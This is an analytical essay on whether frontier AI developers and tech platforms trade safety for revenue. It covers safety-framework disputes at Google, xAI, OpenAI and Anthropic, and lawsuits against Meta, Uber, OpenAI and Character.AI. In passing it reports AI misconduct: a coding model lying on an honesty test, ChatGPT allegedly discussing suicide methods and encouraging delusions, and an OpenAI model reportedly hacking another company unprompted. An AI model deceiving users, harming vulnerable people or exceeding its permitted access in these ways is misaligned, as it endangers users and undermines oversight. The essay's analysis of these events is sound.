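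Outsiders may not even know which model they are using, as a dispute over Google's Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems, shows. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, describes the dispute. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the older evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model since the update. If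 so, Google may well have tested the new model in time but let people use it for a week before publishing the results.

### Companies that interpret their own rules

In August 2025 xAI set an unusually clear limit, saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

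In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

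Under OpenAI's interpretation, it would also be hard for anyone to show that a model had met the condition, because the company says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. No independent body can settle a dispute over whether a model has met it before a release.

California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, but largely let the companies decide what it says. The maximum fine in California is $1m per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Gallagher also points out that Anthropic met the California law with a separate, thinner document, so the more detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary.

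### Exceptions for careless rivals

A developer that expects to race its rivals has a reason to limit its safety commitments, since a less careful rival could overtake it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

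Anthropic already had such an exception. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to apply whenever any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments were conditional in principle from then on, although many people thought they were firm.

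### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a third version and dropped the pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It argued that the danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

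Anthropic (2026) also gave a scientific reason in its announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. However, its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, and passing them does not prove that the models would help someone make a weapon. Even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. One company may also be unable to achieve some of the protections it might need later, such as security against the most capable states.

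Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring a model over one of the next thresholds "could be extremely damaging to the company", because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. If he is right about the pressure, a strict rule can make a company's tests less trustworthy, because the people interpreting the evidence would suffer from a bad result.

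Karnofsky says companies should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He believes very burdensome rules with modest benefits provoke a backlash against safety work in general. He also credits the old policy with making Anthropic build much better defences against people who try to get weapons advice from its models. That goal was difficult but achievable, whereas the next set of requirements would probably have meant stopping for years.

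Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains some promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor at this level has strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
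| One competitor adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that situation, which models of a race predict is the most dangerous.

Critics were angry partly because of what they had heard earlier about the policy. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another pointed out that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei both stood to become very rich from the stock-market listing. Karnofsky replied that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses and presented company commitments as a route to regulation. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that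 many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Anthropic had also relaxed its "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025, about a week before it first used its ASL-3 protections. The revised standard excluded model theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the original standard covered such people, and that stopping them in the time available would have been unrealistic.

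Williams and Freund at first viewed the 2026 change negatively but became more positive. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, and they note that Anthropic has not lowered any existing protection. The new policy requires a report on overall risk every three to six months. The report also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. But Anthropic still largely assesses itself, and must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

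### The four questions

These are the answers for the main cases:

| Case | Knew of the harm? | Had a measure that worked? | Dropped, weakened or delayed it? | Commercial reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, 2024 | No specific harm known | More testing, of uncertain benefit | Yes, by staff accounts | Probably, to meet a launch date |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Yes, from the MASK score | Yes, it could have held the model back | Yes | Unknown |
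| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Knew of a possible danger | Probably | Disputed | Unknown |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | Expected a future danger | Disputed, if rivals carry on | Yes | Partly, since it cited competition |

In no case is the answer to all four questions a clear yes. Evidence of motive is thin because nobody has published internal messages about these decisions like those from Meta, where managers wrote down how much revenue they would give up.

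Anthropic's case is also difficult because its safety and commercial motives nearly always support the same decision. The company says it has to stay at the frontier to influence how the industry handles safety, and it also has to stay there to sell its models. If it could pause without losing customers, it would probably not lose much influence either.

### What developers publish about safety

Commercial pressure could also affect which risks companies study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They split credit for joint papers by author, so a paper with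 two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Company research concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means training models to behave as intended. Most of it concerned models before release. The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems after release. The table gives some of their counts, also expressed as percentages of each group's papers on generative AI.

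| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| All high-risk subjects | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Accuracy | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish evidence that could hurt sales or invite lawsuits and regulation. That is plausible, but it is a weaker explanation because universities, which have no chatbots to sell, published just as small a share of papers on flattery and persuasion. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety overall, at 16% compared with 12% for universities.

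Companies and universities might neglect research on everyday chatbot use for different reasons. Companies have the usage records but may not want to publish what they find, while universities might want to study the problem but cannot get the data. Strauss and colleagues also blame a belief in existential risk, which they say leads researchers to worry more about a model's own abilities than about how people use it. Someone with that belief could study models before release without any commercial motive.

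The study's keyword search for "sycophancy" or "addictive" could also miss a paper on emotional attachment that used neither word, and published papers contain little about work that companies keep private. The study is good evidence of a gap in public knowledge, but neither neglecting a subject nor Meta's decision to end Project Mercury counts as displacement.

### Precautions that cost something

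Developers have also taken precautions that seem to go against their commercial interests. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Only selected organisations could use it, so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

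*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales but gained publicity, closer ties with important organisations and a lower risk of blame for a serious attack, so a company interested only in money might have done the same. Its safety framework did not force the decision, so Anthropic was evidently more careful than its written rules required, though companies can also be less careful than theirs. Williams and Freund note that the February version of the framework had removed all references to cyber operations.

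The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It planned to let anyone download the model and could not withdraw it or control its use after that, so it had good reason to act during training. The change may also have made the model easier to defend to regulators. The commercial loss was probably small, because few customers choose a general-purpose model for its skill at cyberattacks.

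Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outsiders more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

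This access could help a company commercially by reassuring customers and investors, much as a guarantee helps an honest seller in Akerlof's car market. Anthropic made its announcement 11 days before it published its share prospectus. But access, like a guarantee, is also a risk for a company with something to hide. Evaluators who find a serious problem can now embarrass the company in public, though they still have no power to stop a release.

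On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency had asked them to pause cryptography research, but they did not announce a pause in the statement. By keeping the findings private, they give up some scientific prestige and probably little revenue. Because a security agency was involved, their decision is weak evidence of what they would do voluntarily.

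Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists signatories who seldom agree, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. The signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the danger, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors, staff and public support. They also say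 it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

The charge about self-improving AI is hard for Anthropic to dismiss, since the company itself describes the risk. Anthropic announced and explained the February change in public, so "quietly" does not fit it, though the word describes the May 2025 change more fairly. The lobbying charge followed the leak of a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that officials had wanted to see its published proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this reply missed the central objection, because a company that circulates a bill shows what it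 would accept.

Amodei addressed the broader doubts at the listing the next day, though the remarks NPR quotes do not mention the statement. He said Anthropic would train and release its systems only as fast as it could be confident that they were safe and that people could control them, and that it would not give in to commercial or political pressure. This sounds firmer than the written policy, which commits the company to delay only in certain situations. The policy is probably a better guide to the company's commitments, because a speech is not binding and the board has to approve any change to the policy.

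The signatories did not claim that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, which they say are also racing. They single it out because it presents itself as the safe one. Independent ratings give some support to both sides. In its *AI Safety Index* for winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, gave these overall grades:

| Developer | Grade |
|---|---|
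| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

Anthropic had the highest score in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, slightly ahead of OpenAI. No developer scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades came out before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and they depend on how the institute's reviewers weighed very different practices. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement against Anthropic.

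## Lawsuits and settlements, 2023 to 2026

A poor grade from a non-profit can, at most, hurt a developer's reputation. A court can make a company pay for harm and change its product, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has long given social networks a strong defence in the US. It generally protects a website from liability for what its users post. If a stranger's Instagram posts about extreme dieting harm a teenager, her parents can sue the stranger but usually not Instagram.

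### How suits got past Section 230

Lawyers for young users sued over the design of the apps rather than the posts, focusing on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The judge in Los Angeles let their case go to trial because it concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". States could also accuse Meta of deception, because Section 230 does not cover a company's own claims about the safety of its product.

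On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and that its platforms harmed children. According to Fortune (2026), the jurors applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation to reach a total of $375m, which implies 75,000 violations. In August the state won a further judgment of nearly $1bn after a second phase of the case on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, according to EPIC, a privacy campaign group. Public nuisance is a claim that someone has harmed a whole community and should help to repair the damage.

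The day after the Santa Fe verdict, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Jurors awarded her $3m in damages and recommended another $3m as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would too. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

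The jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the woman's illness, not that apps alone had caused it. The small average effects in the deactivation experiments neither prove nor rule out serious harm to one person, so the case depended on evidence about her. The $6m is about 16 minutes of Meta's revenue, but thousands of similar suits are pending, and losing 3,000 of them at $6m each would cost the companies $18bn.

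Several companies have settled rather than take that risk. Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled the first school district's case in May, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit*. By late August, Meta had settled similar suits, and TikTok had agreed to pay $400m in a separate case brought by the US Justice Department (OPB, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, 2026).

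### The states' settlement with Meta

A larger trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey argued that Meta had designed its apps to be addictive, hidden the risks, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company was obsessed with user numbers and that Meta's own studies found that harmful experiences were much more common than it admitted publicly (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*).

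Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. They represented 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Connecticut's attorney general said Meta had "essentially surrendered at trial", according to MLex (2026), but a settlement contains no finding that the allegations are true. Texas settled separately for $1bn. New Mexico pursued its own cases, and Florida refused to sign, calling the payments "peanuts".

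Some of the terms for Meta become stricter if its competitors accept comparable ones. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out both versions.

| | Now | If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment over ten years | $12.2bn | Up to $17.1bn |
| Teenagers' daily limit | Two hours, Facebook and Instagram combined | One hour |
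| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| How long the daily limit lasts | Five years | Ten years |

Meta gives a total of about $18bn, probably because it includes Texas.

Parents can lift the daily limit and the night-time block. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. The settlement bars Meta from showing teenagers the number of likes on posts or offering them cosmetic surgery filters, two measures that it declined to impose on everyone in 2020.

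Other terms are weaker. Autoplay and the personalised feed stay on unless teenagers or their parents switch them off. Few users hid likes when doing so was optional. Videos of at least 22 minutes and messages do not count towards the daily limit. Infinite scroll remains, as Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out (cited in Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

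An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, staff and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations do not bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential, so parents would be no better able to compare apps. Béjar told Newsday (2026) that the agreement lets Meta define harm, and he compared the company's apps to cigarettes, which he said would still be bad for you at two hours a day.

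Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the day the parties announced it. She told them that when a court receives a document at 6 am, "it's good to make sure I take a closer look", but said she would not prolong the case "for a tweak", according to Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

### Paying states to restrain competitors

Meta defends the conditional terms by arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another (*Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026). The argument suits Meta, but the toxicity experiment also supports it, since people whose feeds were filtered spent more time on other sites. Meta accepted the filter ban regardless of what its competitors did, and said that the overnight block would work better if every app had one.

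A time limit applied to every platform would affect some companies more than others. American teenagers spend about 66 minutes a day on Instagram, an hour and a half on TikTok and almost two hours on YouTube, according to Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn't*. It concludes that a one-hour daily limit would reduce use by six minutes per user on Instagram and by up to an hour on its rivals.

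This comparison probably understates Meta's loss, because a limit affects heavy users, not the average user. Suppose half of Instagram's teenagers use it for 12 minutes a day and half for 120, an average of 66. A one-hour limit would not affect the first group but would cut the second group's use by 60 minutes, so average use would fall by 30 minutes. Even so, YouTube and TikTok seem likely to lose more.

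A competitor therefore has good reason to refuse, because it would keep its own heavy users and might gain some of Instagram's. The states have a reason to make it accept, because Meta pays them up to $4.9bn more if the other companies join. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a "bounty" for imposing rules on a company's competitors and could find no precedent for it. The payments could push states to resolve a problem that no company wants to solve alone, but they also give public officials a financial interest in which rules TikTok accepts.

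TikTok has since made a similar offer. In September it settled with Alabama for $116.2m, and will pay another $183.8m if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller considers TikTok's safety commitments weak compared with Meta's. Alabama signed both deals, so it could gain from Meta if TikTok accepts strict rules, and from TikTok if other states accept looser ones.

Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the conditions would ever be met, because the other companies were not parties to the case. The lawyers replied that states were already suing those companies or considering laws that would bind them. In late November, researchers were still saying that the deal would work only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat signed on (Spangler, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*).

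### Does the settlement deter?

The minimum payment is about $1.2bn a year. That is 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201bn, or a little over two days' sales. The maximum would be about 0.9%, and Rossini (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*. Meta's shares rose by about 1% on the day.

Deterrence depends on how the penalty compares with what the company gained from the conduct. No public figure exists for that gain, so revenue is a convenient substitute. Delay also weakens deterrence. Suppose a harmful design earns $1bn a year in profit for ten years, and the company then pays $12.2bn in equal instalments over the next ten. The company pays more than it earned, but at an interest rate of 8%, the profits were worth $6.7bn when it chose the design and the payments only $3.8bn, so the design was still profitable. Multiplying damages,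 Shavell's remedy for harms that never lead to a suit, would also work for late suits.

The time limits may cost Meta more than calculated so far. If US teenagers brought in 3% of its revenue, for example, and the limits cut that by a tenth, Meta would lose another $0.6bn a year. Unlike the limits, the instalments do not depend on how safe Instagram becomes, so the incentive to improve it further has to come from the threat of more suits.

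That threat has grown. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25bn over privacy, which is about 12% of its annual revenue and roughly $12,000 for each resident of the state. Minnesota's minimum share of the multistate deal is about $37 per resident. If the New Mexico order survives, other states may regret settling for so little, although a penalty that large is an obvious target for an appeal.

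Economists at the University of Georgia Terry College of Business doubt that the deal will reduce use the way the tobacco settlements of the 1990s reduced smoking. Smoking fell mainly because cigarette companies passed the cost of the settlements on to smokers through higher prices, but Instagram is free. The comparison leaves out the time limits, which restrict use directly.

### Uber and its drivers' conduct

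Uber's main protection has been its contract with drivers, which treats them as independent contractors. An employer is generally liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but a company that hires an independent contractor usually is not. A passenger who sued Uber therefore needed other grounds. She could argue that Uber itself had been careless, for example in screening drivers, or that it had led her to believe the driver worked for it, which lawyers call apparent agency.

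Juries have treated these arguments differently. In September 2025 a California state jury found that Uber had been negligent but that its negligence was not a substantial factor in a passenger's assault, so it owed her nothing. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix cleared Uber of negligence and defective design, but held it responsible for a driver's rape of a passenger because the driver was its apparent agent, and awarded her $8.5m. That verdict weakens the protection Uber gets from classing its drivers as contractors, but does not show that Uber neglected safety. A second federal jury also found Uber liable that year, and in October Uber settled before the third federal trial.

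A private arbitrator went further in a case about a road death. In 2023 an Uber driver in Orange County, California, pulled over beside a fast road after a passenger vomited in his car. He left her there with her friend, Emily Normandin-Parker, and traffic killed Normandin-Parker. Uber argued that it was a technology platform connecting riders with independent drivers. The arbitrator, a retired judge named Richard Stone, rejected this and awarded her parents $40m from Uber and the driver jointly. He made the award in July 2026, and the family's lawyers released it in September, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026).

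Uber said the decision was wrong. The decision sets no precedent for courts. Stone wrote that no witness had been entirely credible. The case went to arbitration because Uber's terms of service still require it for most disputes, though not for sexual assault claims. Other passengers might never have heard of the decision if the lawyers had not chosen to publish it.

### OpenAI and the makers of companions

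Section 230 should protect chatbot companies less than social media companies, since a chatbot's answer is the company's own product rather than a user's post. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her suit against Character.AI over her son's death, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's words were protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026.

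Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if all of that is true, a court could still ask why ChatGPT continued the conversation after detecting the danger so often.

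More than a dozen private suits followed. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the complaints include claims that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

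In August, Alabama's attorney general began investigating how an OpenAI model had been able to hack another American AI company unprompted, according to the office's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026).

### The case against design liability

Mike Masnick, no admirer of Meta, thinks the March verdicts should frighten anyone who runs a website. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an Instagram with all the same features but only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would get addicted, so the harm must come from users' posts, and Section 230 is supposed to shield platforms from liability for those. The law professor Eric Goldman likewise calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory". Every forum has to put its posts in some order.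 Meta can afford to defend that choice before a jury, but the legal costs could bankrupt a small forum even if it won.

The paint example shows that design needs content to do harm, but design can still contribute to that harm. A manufacturer is liable for faulty brakes even though they do no damage in a parked car. Some features are easier than others to separate from speech. A court can judge a notification sent to a child at 2 am without reading it, but it can hardly judge a recommendation system without asking what the system recommended, so Masnick's objection is strongest when applied to recommendation systems. His worry about small services is sound, though legislators could address much of it by limiting such claims to the largest companies.

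Keller argues that settlements let states obtain by private agreement what the First Amendment would stop them from imposing by law, and that teenagers have no chance to object. An article in Lawfare calls the Meta deal "jawboning", meaning official pressure on a platform to restrict speech that the government could not restrict itself. Meta's consent to the terms, which a judge approved within a day, does not settle whether the state may limit what a 17-year-old reads at midnight. Checking ages also requires more data about everyone.

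### Before or after the lawsuits

| Measure | Date | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram makes new under-16s' accounts private by default | July 2021 | Two years before the states sued |
| Instagram's Teen Accounts | September 2024 | 11 months after they sued |
| OpenAI's less flattering GPT-5 | August 2025 | Weeks before the Raine suit |
| OpenAI's parental controls | September 2025 | A month after the Raine suit |
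| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | October 2025 | A year after a mother sued |
| Uber announces stricter US background checks | June 2026 | After two federal verdicts |

Companies took some important steps before anyone sued them over the harm in question, so legal exposure is not their only motive. They took more of these steps after being sued, but the timing doesn't prove that lawsuits were the cause, because bad publicity and the threat of new laws usually arrived at about the same time.

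Hidden likes are a more telling case because the feature hardly changed. Meta had test results by 2020, offered the feature as an option in 2021, and agreed in the second week of a trial to make it the default for teenagers.

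## Whether frontier AI developers will repeat the pattern

Many critics expect AI companies to treat safety much as Meta and Uber have, and they usually argue by analogy:

1. Social networks and labour apps put revenue before safety because engagement, lock-in, data and cheap labour made safety expensive.
2. Frontier AI developers face the same incentives.
3. Companies that face the same incentives behave in the same way.

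Frontier AI developers will therefore put revenue before safety too. Critics rarely state the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Internal documents support the first premise for some decisions, such as Meta's cap on the revenue its ad-vetting team could give up. But Meta also adopted Teen Accounts, which its staff expected to reduce use, so the evidence shows only that the premise is sometimes true, and the conclusion can be no stronger. People also study Meta and Uber largely because things went wrong there, so these cases cannot show how often companies with the same incentives avoid scandals. Rose's airline study avoided this selection bias by following large carriers whatever their safety records. It linked lower profits to more accidents, but found no clear effect among the very largest carriers.

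### Where AI developers get their money

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Anthropic carries no ads and gets about 80% of its business from companies, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. EMARKETER forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September and together brought in 74% of revenue.

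OpenAI's revenue mix lies somewhere between Anthropic's and Meta's. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that business customers bring in more than half of its revenue (吕, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, 2026). Total revenue was $10bn in the third quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Ad revenue was running at $2bn a year before the holidays and $3bn after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). Those rates are 5% and 7.5% of annualized third-quarter revenue, though the second probably includes a seasonal spike.

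With ads at 5% of its revenue, OpenAI would lose 0.5% of revenue from a safety measure that cut ad income by a tenth. Meta would lose almost 10% from the same cut. OpenAI therefore has a much weaker incentive than Meta to protect ad income at the expense of safety, but that incentive is growing quickly, since ads were bringing in only $1bn a year in August.

A company can want more usage without selling ads. OpenAI set its goal of 5% more daily users months before it introduced ads. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions. Under usage-based charges, a coding agent that needlessly rereads files adds to the customer's bill and to the developer's revenue. But business customers can check their bills, and many already use a second supplier. Sacra notes that companies often move work between OpenAI and Anthropic as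 new models appear. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

The second premise is therefore fairly accurate for free consumer chatbots but much less so for models sold to businesses. Weak lock-in rewards good work because customers can leave an unreliable supplier, but they can also leave a slow one, which makes delaying a release more expensive.

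### Does the frontier select for profit?

Some people who work on AI policy think the source of a developer's revenue hardly matters. They argue that building the best models takes enormous amounts of computing, which only investors and large technology companies can pay for, and that these backers want a return. If a developer gives up profit for safety, the backers will fund a less careful one instead, so only companies that maximise profit will stay at the frontier, regardless of their charters.

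OpenAI's removal of its profit caps fits this argument. But investors had funded the company for six years with the caps in place, and the public bought Anthropic's shares even though the company stated on the first page of its prospectus that directors must balance shareholders' interests against other people's. Investors evidently accept some limits on the pursuit of profit, at least when they still expect high returns.

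How much developers will sacrifice for safety probably depends on whether a precaution costs money or delays a release. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6bn in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0bn in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). An extra 2% of third-quarter revenue for safeguards would have cost $340m. If a delayed model had stopped revenue growing that quarter, revenue would have been $5.4bn lower. A developer could pay for safety staff and tests for years without falling behind, but it might lose its place at the frontier after a few long delays.

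Companies under similar pressure have also made different choices, which counts against the third premise. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the US military every lawful use of its models, because that could include mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors it could lose customers over the dispute. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to supply the military. Claude's popularity rose for a time afterwards, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused.

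Another reason to expect AI developers to behave differently is that many of their employees joined because they worried about AI. In July 2026 senior staff from several developers signed a statement calling on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. But they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", so they did not expect any one employer to act alone. When OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back Altman in 2023, many of them had shares to sell.

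Anthropic argues that it should stay at the frontier because a careful leader can raise its rivals' standards. Other companies followed it in publishing safety frameworks, though governments were also pressing for them, including at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But weaker terms can spread in the same way. OpenAI added an exception for cases where rivals are careless six months after Anthropic widened its own. Anthropic deserves some blame for the spread of these exceptions if it gets credit for the spread of the frameworks.

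### Which harms customers will punish

A law firm that buys an AI contract checker will probably notice if the checker invents a clause, and can switch to a competitor. Developers who sell to businesses therefore have a good commercial reason to reduce this kind of error, much as sellers do in Shavell's model when customers know a product's risks.

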